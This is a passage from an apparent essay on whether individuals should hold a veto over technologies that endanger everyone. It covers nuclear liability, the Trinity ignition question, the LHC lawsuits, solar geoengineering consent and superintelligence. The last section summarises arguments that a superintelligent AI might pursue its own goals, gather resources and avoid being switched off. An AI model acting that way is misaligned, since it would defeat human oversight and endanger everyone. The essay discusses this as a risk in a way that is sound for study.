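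The argument for a veto over superintelligence rests on the claim that nobody could compensate for extinction. Compensation can fail because whoever caused the harm cannot pay, because the victim is dead, because no institution survives to pay, or because the loss has no price. A reactor accident can involve all of these except the collapse of every institution.

Price-Anderson was mainly a response to the problem of companies that could not pay for the harm they caused. This problem is not limited to reactors. Whipple and Okrent (1978) looked for other large technologies that could cause damage far beyond the insurance and assets of whoever was responsible. In such cases the company's wealth limits what victims can recover, even if no law does. But reactor owners can pool their money to cover the shortfall, as American owners now must, and a government can add more, as Japan's did after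 Fukushima.

Nobody can compensate the dead. McMillan expected a core melt to kill hundreds or thousands of people, and a fund could pay only their families. But a pedestrian killed by a car can't be compensated either. If that were enough to give each person a veto, it would forbid driving as well as superintelligence.

Money cannot make up for some losses, even when the victim is alive and the injurer is rich. After a nuclear accident, a court can award a family the market value of their contaminated farm, but the family may have wanted to stay for reasons that the market price doesn't reflect. Extinction would involve far more of this kind of loss, including the loss of languages and traditions that nobody owns or could sell.

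Every part of Price-Anderson depends on survivors, from the insurers to the courts and Congress. Only extinction would remove all of them, along with the relatives who might have received the money. The threat of damages also could not make a developer more careful to avoid extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

This difference matters less to each victim than it first appears. If a woman dies in a reactor accident, paying her children does not undo her death. But she might have been willing to accept the risk partly because she knew that someone would provide for them. Extinction removes that reason, so it is worse than an ordinary death in a way that she could care about beforehand.

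### Can people be paid in advance?

Since nobody could pay compensation after extinction, developers might try to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Nuclear power offers a precedent, because a reactor's neighbours also use electricity. On the government study's figures, someone living near one of the first hundred American plants had a 2 in 10 billion chance each year of dying promptly in an accident. At $10 million per life, roughly the rate American regulators have used, a fair price for that risk is a fifth of a cent a year. If the true risk were several hundred times greater, the price would be about a dollar. A small discount on electricity bills could cover it, but the discount would have to be specific to the neighbours, because customers a hundred miles away get the same cheap power at less risk.

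The neighbours could reply that nobody asked them. Nozick's example of a neighbourhood public address system gives this reply some support. Each resident spends one day a year running the system, playing records and telling stories. You have often enjoyed listening, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick denies that you must give up a day when your turn comes. If he is right, electricity the neighbours never requested can hardly oblige them to accept a chance of death.

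But a benefit can compensate people without obliging them to agree. Damages still compensate an injured pedestrian who did not choose to exchange a broken leg for money. So cheap electricity could make up for a reactor leaving a neighbour worse off, but it would not resolve her complaint that other people took the decision for her.

A developer can buy people's acceptance only if they are able to refuse. Holt (2026) lists bills in Congress that would require the consent of state and local governments before anyone could site a nuclear waste repository in their area. A county that can refuse can also bargain for jobs or money. But if the county accepts, a resident who voted against the deal still has not agreed to it.

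The sums are much larger for superintelligence. At the same $10 million per life, compensating people for a 1 per cent chance of extinction would cost $100,000 each, or $800 trillion for eight billion people, several times what the world produces in a year. Poorer people might settle for less, but a rate that regulators use for tiny risks probably understates what people would demand for a 1 per cent chance of death.

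Developers could offer future benefits instead of cash, such as cures for diseases, but these would arrive only after people had begun to bear the risk. Under McCarthy's theory, they could still count as compensation, because a good enough chance of a longer life can outweigh a small chance of an early death. Someone who is seriously ill might accept that exchange, while a healthy 20-year-old might refuse it whatever the developers offered. Without asking them, developers cannot know whether they have offered enough.

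## The Trinity test and the Large Hadron Collider: small chances of destroying everyone

A reactor accident leaves most people alive to help the victims and pay for the damage, but some physicists have had to consider whether an experiment could kill everyone. Before the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, in a test called Trinity, some of its scientists had worried that the heat might ignite the atmosphere. In 2008, when CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. As far as anyone can now tell, neither danger was real, but in both cases a few people decided for everyone else that it was safe to go ahead.

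### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer led a small group of physicists studying how nuclear weapons might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton.

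Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, checked the idea and found it incredibly unlikely. He recalled in a 1991 interview that this quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer (Horgan, 2015, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Teller later had Emil Konopinski make a fuller calculation. At the test, Enrico Fermi relieved the tension by jokingly taking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

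Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946. Fusion can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. To be safe, they exaggerated the gain by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most dangerous likely reaction. They compared this gain with the energy that hot electrons radiate as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it would escape without heating the air nearby.

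The air would have lost more energy than fusion produced at every temperature. Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reports that at 11 billion degrees fusion would produce only a thousandth of the energy being lost. The gap narrowed as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. It would have had to heat a sphere about 57 metres in radius, because energetic particles would escape from anything smaller. Even a perfectly efficient bomb would have needed about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material to do this, while Trinity used about six kilograms of plutonium.

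The three physicists still allowed a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and said that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes this as a sign that the people in charge of Trinity did not know it was safe, and likens their decision to the release of new AI models. But the caveat dates from the year after the test, and Bethe remembered the question as settled beforehand. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) called existing bombs safe "by enormous margins", though he wanted a fresh check before anyone tested an improved one.

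Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking the worry seriously but criticises how they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and people who wanted the bomb for their country had a motive to find it safe. Ord suggests that a separate team could have repeated the analysis while another made the best case for stopping. He also cites the Bravo test of 1954, which was three times as powerful as its designers predicted because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. An error of that size would have made no difference at Trinity, where the bomb had at most 1/250,000 of the material needed for the feared catastrophe. But an overlooked reaction might have mattered, and an independent team would have had a better chance of finding one.

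### Three chances in a million

Compton is often said to have set a limit on the risk he would accept. The story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who described a conversation with him in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. According to Buck, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

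There are good reasons to doubt this. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. When another scientist revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The written calculation supports him to the extent that it compares rates of energy gain and loss and contains no probability of disaster.

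Suppose, though, that Compton did accept three chances in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected number of deaths was about 7,000. That is more than the higher estimate of cancer deaths from an average atmospheric test. Each person's risk would have been about 1 in 330,000, which is above the threshold of 1 in 500,000 in Smith's revolver example. By that threshold, Trinity would have violated the rights of everyone alive.

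The figure of 7,000 is an average of two possible outcomes, since the test would have killed either nobody in this way or 2.3 billion people. Häggström does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million risk to today's eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths. He takes the result seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

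Whatever the right number was, almost none of those 2.3 billion people could have objected to the risk, because the project was secret, and a right to refuse the risk would have been of little use to people who did not know about it.

### The cosmic-ray argument

The Large Hadron Collider sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel and makes them collide. Critics feared that the collisions might produce black holes. They also feared strangelets, hypothetical particles that could set off a reaction turning the whole Earth into the same substance.

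*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) sets out CERN's reasons for thinking the collider safe. It argues that similar collisions have already happened many times in nature without destroying the Earth. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, can strike the Earth with more energy than anything the collider produces. Since the Earth formed, more than 30,000 billion billion of them have hit it at least as hard as the collider's protons hit each other. That is equivalent to running the collider's entire planned programme about 100,000 times, and cosmic rays hitting the Sun have matched the programme about a billion times.

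The Earth has survived cosmic rays, but this is weaker evidence that the collider is safe than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if they had destroyed it. The survival of distant stars does not have this problem. A better objection to the cosmic-ray argument is that cosmic rays arrive at nearly the speed of light, so anything they create might fly through the Earth, whereas a head-on collision between two beams could create something slow enough to stay.

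Ellis and colleagues reply that a black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth. One without a charge would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser, and these stars still exist. Ellis and colleagues also expect any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, although nobody has observed this directly. Four of the five authors worked at CERN, so they were hardly neutral, but anyone could check their reasoning, whereas outsiders could not check the reasoning behind the Trinity test beforehand.

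### The collider in court

Walter Wagner had raised similar fears in 1999 about an earlier collider on Long Island. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in print that the idea of the machine making black holes was not credible. In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that the American agencies helping to build it had to assess its effect on the environment first.

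In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. The law covered only "major Federal actions", and the United States had paid less than 10 per cent of the construction cost and had no vote on CERN's council. She added that policy disagreements belong in the political process. But twenty European states controlled the collider, which endangered everyone if Wagner was right. The political process therefore offered little help to Wagner, whose government could not vote at CERN, and even less to people in countries that had no connection with it.

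The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) because Wagner lacked standing. The judges held that speculative fear of future harm is not an injury, and that an order against the American government would not have stopped CERN. Several physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, had also argued that Wagner had suffered no injury particular to himself. Linus Pauling's suit over nuclear tests had failed for the same reason. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode*, a summary of the physicists' brief, describes Wagner's suit as an attempt at a "judicial veto".

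A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, received a fuller answer. Germany is a member of CERN, and she wanted the German government to push to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already used, at least until someone had disproved the warnings empirically. That would have given her a weaker veto.

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to take up her complaint, but it said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Before a scientific project goes ahead, current knowledge must practically rule out harm on an apocalyptic scale. If scientists are discussing a plausible way such harm could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions, and must hold back if it is taking part in the project. Everyone has to live with the residual risk that remains, because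 no one can disprove every imaginable chain of events.

*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that her complaint failed because she could not "give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". Even the scientists she relied on claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The judges reasoned that if this were enough, officials could not tell serious warnings from idle prophecies, and experiments in nuclear physics would become impossible. This is the same stalemate problem, except that warnings rather than refusals would block action. A higher court in Münster later also rejected her claim, according to Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules*.

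Under the German standard, the government weighs the evidence and the courts check only that it has done so responsibly, so no individual has a veto. But each person is entitled to expect more than that a project's benefits will outweigh its harms. Much also depends on whether the people running the project can credibly rule out disaster. CERN's physicists said they could, but AI leaders who warn of extinction cannot say the same.

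### Is it worse for you if everyone else dies too?

A government has obvious reasons to treat a threat to everyone as worse than a threat to one person, but it is less clear that the threatened person does. Suppose one machine gives each of 2.3 billion people a separate three-in-a-million chance of dying, so it will almost certainly kill about 7,000 of them. Another has a three-in-a-million chance of killing everybody at once. Your own chance of dying is the same with both. If you object because you have a right not to be killed, your objection seems equally strong in each case.

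Counting the other victims does not strengthen the case for a veto, because a veto is supposed to rest on one person's claim. For the same reason, contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject any principle permitting it, usually compares people's objections one at a time. The end of humanity would also prevent countless future lives, but that is not a loss to you. The fact that extinction would kill everyone and be irreversible can strengthen your own objection only through something that matters to you.

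Being unable to escape a universal risk helps explain why someone might need a veto over it, but not why the second imaginary machine would be worse for you than the first. People who fear a reactor can move away, as some residents near Charlotte did. Moving works like a private veto, since it ends the risk to one person without stopping the activity. Nobody can move away from the atmosphere, so a refusal could have protected you from Trinity only by stopping the test. But the people of Rongelap couldn't escape the fallout either, and the two imaginary machines are equally inescapable.

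Only the second machine could leave no one alive to compensate anyone. As with a reactor accident, the lack of compensation matters mainly to people with dependants, so it does not strengthen the objection of a man with no family or friends. Survivors of a disaster can also learn from it and change the rules, but this does not help the people who died.

A more convincing answer is that extinction would destroy everything else a person cares about. Some parents take separate flights so that one crash cannot kill them both. This makes neither parent safer, and it roughly doubles the chance that their children will lose a parent, but it almost eliminates the chance that they will lose both. The precaution is reasonable because losing the second parent would be much worse than losing the first. Similarly, the first machine is more likely to kill at least one of your friends or relatives, but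 only the second could kill all of them and end every project you hoped would outlast you.

This can greatly change how much risk a person should accept. Someone who considers extinction ten times as bad as her own death has as much reason to refuse a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction as a 1 in 100,000 chance that only she dies. That gives her a personal reason to want what the German court required, that the probability of a harm be kept lower when the harm is greater.

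The difficulty is that people care about different things. A hermit who would not mind if humanity ended has no extra objection, yet it would be strange if his veto counted for less than his neighbour's. A law could avoid this by setting one limit for everybody, based on what most people care about, but it would then protect a common interest instead of enforcing each person's refusal.

Universality also means that nobody outside the risk can judge it. When a reactor threatens a town, a judge who lives elsewhere can decide between the company and the residents. If the atmosphere had burned, every possible judge would have died, so nobody could have overruled an objector from a position of safety. In other ways, universality weakens the objection. The scientists at Trinity had a strong reason to be careful because they would have died with everyone else. The repairman in Hansson's gas leak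 could complain of being sacrificed to protect others, but a burning atmosphere would have singled nobody out. People could still complain that others had more to gain from the test.

### Jonas's prohibition

Perhaps the main objection to gambling on humanity's survival is not that it wrongs any one person. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas took this view in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He argued that nobody may stake the existence of humanity on the outcome of an action. He accepted that people gamble with their own lives and, to some extent, with other people's interests, since hardly any action avoids doing so. He also thought that a statesman might risk his nation's future to avert a still greater evil. But he held that humanity as a whole has no right to commit suicide, even if an individual may have one.

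This prohibition is stronger than a veto in one respect, because nobody can waive it. Even if all 2.3 billion people had agreed to a three-in-a-million chance of extinction, so that nobody vetoed Trinity, Jonas's rule would still have forbidden it. The rule also avoids the problem of the hermit, since it doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. But it gives no special standing to the person who refuses, since anyone else can equally point out that the gamble is wrong.

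The obvious objection to Jonas's rule is that it forbids too much, because he counted even a bare possibility of the end of humanity as an unacceptable risk. Häggström observes that crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Nobody thinks this makes it wrong to cross the street. The collider could not have gone ahead if imagining a disaster had been enough to stop it.

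Jonas's defenders could adopt something like the German standard and forbid only dangers that current science cannot practically rule out. That would allow the collider and street-crossing, but it would still forbid a project with a real three-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, however useful the project was. Some tolerance for small chances seems unavoidable, but a limit for each project would not be enough, because small chances add up. A thousand experiments that each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would together have a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

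Refusing to act can also risk humanity's existence. In 1942 Teller's fear applied to a German bomb as much as to an American one, so abandoning the American project would not have removed the danger. By the time of Trinity, though, Germany had surrendered. If a government refused to test a way of deflecting asteroids because the test might go wrong, everyone would remain exposed to asteroids. If every option carries some chance of extinction, Jonas's rule forbids them all. People would then have to compare the chances, which Jonas hoped to rule out.

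## Solar geoengineering: acting and not acting both put people at risk

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate reflection of sunlight into space to cool the Earth. It is a real case in which refusing one risk leaves people exposed to another, like the imaginary asteroid defence that nobody dares to test. Supporters say it could protect the people who suffer most from global warming, while opponents say it could harm people all over the world who never agreed to it.

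The best-known method imitates volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas formed droplets that spread around the world, reflected some sunlight and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Svoboda and colleagues (2011) describe proposals to produce the same effect by putting sulphur compounds into the stratosphere. Aircraft would have to keep adding more, because the droplets fall out within a year or two. The flights would probably cost billions of dollars a year, which a single rich government could afford. According to Clark (2023), a global switch to renewable energy costs trillions a year.

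Clark adds that the particles would not restore the climate the world had before. They would not remove the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic, and they would affect regions differently. Less sunlight also means less evaporation and so less rain, and a badly designed programme could weaken the monsoons in Asia or Africa. A farmer whose rains failed would have a complaint against whoever sent up the planes, although she would struggle to prove that the particles had caused that drought.

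Stopping suddenly would be dangerous too. If the particles were offsetting one degree of warming and a war grounded the aircraft, most of that degree could return within about a decade. That is several times faster than the Earth is warming now, and it would leave farmers and wildlife little time to adapt. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping spare aircraft, since they would have some months to restart the programme. But once the particles were offsetting a lot of warming, even people who had opposed the programme would depend on it. A veto would therefore protect people much better before the programme began than afterwards.

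### The balloon that never flew

David Keith and Frank Keutsch at Harvard University designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), in which a balloon would release a small amount of particles about 20 kilometres up and measure how they behaved. According to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), SCoPEx would have been the first outdoor experiment in putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. In 2019 Harvard set up an outside committee to advise on whether and how the experiment should go ahead.

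The team planned to start by testing the balloon and its equipment on a flight in June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. In its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation stressed that the balloon would release nothing. It also said it would make the final decision itself, and would launch only if the flight was legal and "ethically appropriate".

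Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. The Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in all four countries, heard about the flight from an Indigenous campaign network, not from Harvard. On 24 February 2021 its president and the leaders of three Swedish environmental groups sent the advisory committee an open letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021). They warned that solar geoengineering could have catastrophic effects on the weather, be dangerous to stop suddenly, and cause governments to lose the will to cut emissions. They also complained that almost everyone on the committee lived in the United States and nobody came from Sweden. They wrote that this kind of research must not advance without "full, global consensus on its acceptability".

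In *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021), Keith said that most climate scientists did not share the Council's view of the danger. He said the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the Swedish government, and had offered to meet the Council after it raised concerns. The Council declined, and its vice-president, Åsa Larsson Blind, accepted that the first flight carried limited risk but said a dialogue would look like a negotiation, as if the tests could go ahead after some adjustments.

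On 31 March the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, with Harvard's agreement. The advisory committee said it would listen to Swedish and Indigenous people before making any recommendation about equipment flights. In June more than 30 Indigenous organisations joined the Council in asking Harvard to end the project.

SCoPEx never flew. The team had suspended work by August 2023, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing it. The university's official statement, *An Update on SCoPEx* (Shaw and Stock), gave no reason. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* blamed opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous people for the lack of field tests. In *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, Talati (2024) defends the committee, which she had co-chaired, but thinks Harvard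 created it a bit too late, after the researchers had designed the experiment.

### Who refused, and for whom

Oksanen's *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) describes the outcome as effectively the kind of veto that Indigenous peoples had sought for decades over mining and similar projects on their land. Keith came close to agreeing when he told a journalist, "If it is Harvard against indigenous peoples, we can't proceed."

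The Council stopped the flight, or at least helped to, but it had no formal power to do so. The Swedish Space Corporation could have launched anyway. The refusal worked because a public fight with an Indigenous people would have been too damaging for Harvard, and a less sympathetic group with an equally good objection might have achieved nothing. A moral veto would also imply that the flight would have been wrong, which the cancellation does not prove.

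The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples tells governments to seek free and informed consent before they approve projects affecting Indigenous land, but the people give that consent as a group, through their own institutions. No single Saami herder could have vetoed or authorised the flight on that basis.

Members of a group can also disagree with each other. Oksanen describes an experiment off Haida Gwaii, on Canada's Pacific coast, in which a company put iron into the sea to fertilise it. One of the two Haida band councils there had approved the project, but many Haida said the council did not speak for the community. At the Great Barrier Reef, by contrast, researchers who wanted to brighten clouds with sea spray first asked a local Indigenous organisation, which agreed and sent an observer.

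The Saami Council opposed the experiment anywhere in the world, not only on its own land. If "full, global consensus" means that everyone must agree, any one person could block the research. Oksanen thinks the Council may have weakened its position by demanding too much, since governments that come to want geoengineering could leave out a group whose condition nobody can meet. When the project ended in 2024, the Council called for a global dialogue and for decisions that include the people most affected, and a share in the decision is much easier to grant than a veto.

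The flight itself is a weak case for a veto because a balloon carrying instruments does not change anyone's weather. The Council answered that the flight was a step towards a technology that would change the weather for everyone. This is a reasonable worry, since a technology becomes harder to stop once money and careers depend on it. But several more decisions had to be made before a fleet of aircraft could follow the balloon. Someone who was sure of a veto over the fleet would have little need for one over the balloon. The Council could not be sure of one, so it had good reason to object early.

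### What would count as consent?

A government that wanted everyone's consent to geoengineering would have to decide what counts as consent. *Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong 2016) examines three possibilities and finds serious problems with each.

Wong considers it practically impossible to get explicit consent, the kind a patient gives before an operation, from everyone whom geoengineering would affect, and impossible to get it from people not yet born. Even a signed form from every adult on Earth might not be enough, because scientists are too uncertain about the effects to inform people properly, and somebody who cannot opt out has hardly agreed freely.

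A government could instead infer that people have implicitly agreed to a technology if they already tolerate another that is equally risky. But nobody knows the probabilities well enough to say which technologies are equally risky. People's choices in one part of life are also a poor guide to what they would accept in another. A miner's choice to take a dangerous job for higher pay doesn't show what risks she would accept for the whole planet. Wong adds that this method would put experts in charge, because they could announce that the public had consented without asking it.

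Relying on hypothetical consent also avoids having to ask people, but Wong, like Hansson, doubts that it adds anything to the theorist's assumptions. He also thinks people could not agree on those assumptions, because geoengineering raises questions about how humans ought to live as well as how safe they will be. Larsson Blind, for example, told Kahn and Levien that people should adapt to nature, "not the other way around". A theorist who asks whether citizens without such beliefs would consent has already left out her reason for refusing.

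Wong recommends none of the three, arguing that the choice depends on what kind of government a person considers legitimate. Critics who call geoengineering undemocratic because people cannot decide on it directly assume that democracy means taking part. Someone who prefers representative democracy might be satisfied if legitimate institutions decided on everybody's behalf. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) similarly denies that opting out of such decisions is a fundamental democratic right. This is convincing within one country, because people who lose a vote can still help to replace the government. But there is no world parliament to represent both a Saami herder and a farmer in Niger.

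Wong also outlines a more flexible approach, in which the type of consent depends on the technology and on the political beliefs of the people affected. Since spraying sulphates would affect so many people, it would probably call for something other than explicit consent. The awkward result is that the more people a project endangers, the less actual agreement it would need, because it is harder to ask them all. The American courts had treated Pauling's complaint about fallout in much the same way.

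### The people who would suffer from a refusal

Heat already kills people, and many of those most exposed have done little to cause it. Horton points out in *One Good Reason Why the Left Should Give Geoengineering a Second Look* that high temperatures damage crops and that the losses will be worst in the global South. Poor people there often live off the local land, and those on low-lying coasts may be unable to move when the sea rises. He therefore expects developing countries to gain most from solar geoengineering. In 2016 he and Keith argued that rich countries have a moral obligation to research it for the sake of the global poor.

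Hourdequin, replying to Horton and Keith in *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'*, objects that they consider who would benefit but neglect who gets to decide and whose point of view counts. She wants people to settle at the outset how to govern the research. Svoboda and colleagues (2019) are closer to Horton and Keith. In *The potential for climate engineering with stratospheric sulfate aerosol*, they see a strong case for more research, especially into whether the particles could reduce the injustice that emissions cause, though they accept that the particles might create new injustices.

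If Horton and Keith are right about the benefits, a veto over geoengineering would do far more harm than a veto over somebody's drive to work. Suppose that a labourer in Niger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from heat over the next decade, and that the particles would halve this risk but give a herder in another country a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from changed weather. If the herder vetoes the programme, he avoids a risk of 1 in 10,000 but leaves the labourer with an extra risk of 1 in 2,000, which is five times as large. On these figures, contractualists would find the labourer's objection stronger than the herder's, so taking individuals seriously does not automatically lead to a veto.

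The herder can reply that whoever launches the particles would be doing something to him, whereas he would only be failing to help the labourer. Many people think this distinction between doing and allowing matters a great deal, and it gives him a fair defence, because he did not heat the planet. That defence is much weaker for the governments of countries that have burned most of the world's coal and oil. They helped create the labourer's risk, so if they also blocked something that would reduce it, they would be doing more than failing to help.

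It makes little difference that nobody can name the people who will die of heat. If the unidentified cancer victims of nuclear testing had a complaint, so do they. Demographers can say roughly where they live and what work they do, which is more than anyone can yet say about the people whom the geoengineering particles would kill.

Opponents of geoengineering can care about her too, and can point out that she would also benefit from faster cuts in emissions, hardier crops and somewhere cool to rest. They fear that politicians will delay the cuts if they believe particles can cool the planet, which would leave her in more danger than before. This is probably the most important factual disagreement between the two sides, and SCoPEx could not have settled it, because the experiment would have studied only the particles. If the fear is mistaken, though, blocking research protects nobody and prevents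 people in hot countries from finding out whether the particles would help them.

### Start-ups, bans and a call for non-use

In 2022, while Harvard's committee was still deliberating, an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico. The company sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to make up for their emissions. The quantities were far too small to affect the climate, but in January 2023 the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments, objecting that the company had not sought consent from it or from nearby communities.

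Other solar geoengineering projects have more money. Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles, and says it would use them only if governments asked it to. That year, a British government agency also announced a research programme of about £57 million that includes small outdoor experiments.

Resistance has grown as well. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Hundreds of academics have signed a 2022 call for governments to agree never to use solar geoengineering and to stop funding its development. African environment ministers backed a non-use agreement in 2023. At the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024, governments could not agree even on a Swiss proposal for an expert group to study the subject. Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar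 geoengineering experiment* (2024), a campaign statement, gives the credit to countries of the global South.

The African ministers' opposition is a problem for Horton and Keith's argument, because the ministers represent many of the people the research is supposed to help. A rich country that cooled Africa against the wishes of African governments would be relying on hypothetical consent even though those governments had refused. But a minister who works in an air-conditioned office may not speak for a labourer who works in the fields, just as one band council did not speak for all the Haida.

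None of these refusals could protect the people who made them from a government determined to act. Florida can ban releases over Florida, but particles released elsewhere would drift over it. Only a few rich or powerful countries could keep a fleet of aircraft flying for decades, so those countries would decide for everyone if the decision were left to whoever launches first.

Wealthy people would still have an advantage if everyone had a veto. Without an agreement, the Earth keeps warming, and people with air conditioning and money for imported food suffer least. They can keep refusing for a long time, while the labourer in Niger suffers most of the harm. One alternative is a weaker veto, under which the herder's objection stands until the countries launching the particles guarantee to compensate him for his losses if the rains fail. Rich countries that still refused after that could owe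 the labourer protection from the heat. Someone would then have to answer both the herder's claim and the labourer's, but neither could decide for the other.

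## Building superintelligence: the case for an individual veto

Governments would probably have to approve any serious programme to cool the planet, but private companies are already deciding how quickly to build more capable AI. Häggström compares the head of such a company to a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it begins to lift. The driver asks his three passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, and most people would think one refusal should be enough to stop him. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

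A veto seems natural in the taxi partly because only three people hold one and a refusal delays the others by just five minutes. With superintelligence, everyone would hold a veto, and the others would lose far more than five minutes if one person refused.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses a harsher comparison. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as saying that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and calling this "a total dereliction of duty". Playing Russian roulette with other people's lives is outrageous largely because they haven't agreed to it. But Russell is accusing governments of failing to protect people, and a government could answer that charge with strict regulation even if some of its citizens still refused the remaining risk.

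The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody could give informed consent to superintelligence, because nobody can explain or predict what it would do. If he is right, building it would be impermissible even if all eight billion people agreed to it, which would amount to a prohibition like Jonas's instead of a veto. But people may volunteer for the first human trial of a drug when doctors do not know what it will do, provided the volunteers understand that. A woman who knows that superintelligence might cure her or kill her, and that nobody can tell her the odds, could accept the risk on similar terms. She could not accept it for her neighbour, though, whom a veto would protect.

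### How likely is a catastrophe?

The argument for a veto assumes that building superintelligence would expose everyone to a risk of extinction. Häggström argues that companies may soon build a machine that is far better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. Unless they give it goals that suit human beings, it may pursue other goals at our expense. A machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so it could come into conflict with people even if it had no goal of harming them.

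Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, is less sure. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he doubts that a machine could master moral philosophy and never use it to question a goal such as making paperclips. He returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, after reading a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. He suspects that their scenario overlooks practical bottlenecks but concludes that governments need to be more cautious about AI. His doubts are a reason to lower the probability of extinction, but he does not claim that they bring it near zero.

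Some of the highest estimates come from people who build the technology. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported the view of a senior employee, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *On AI Doom*, a Substack essay, repeats two older estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a "really, really bad outcome" at 25 per cent, and Elon Musk put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent. Both figures are higher than the chance of someone dying in one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, which is about 17 per cent.

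These figures are guesses about different outcomes, and Amodei's may include disasters that most people would survive. Nobody can check them against past cases. But the argument for a veto does not need an exact figure, because even a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction would be far above the threshold in Smith's revolver example.

Assessments of existing models are much more reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as low. It had rated the risk as very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

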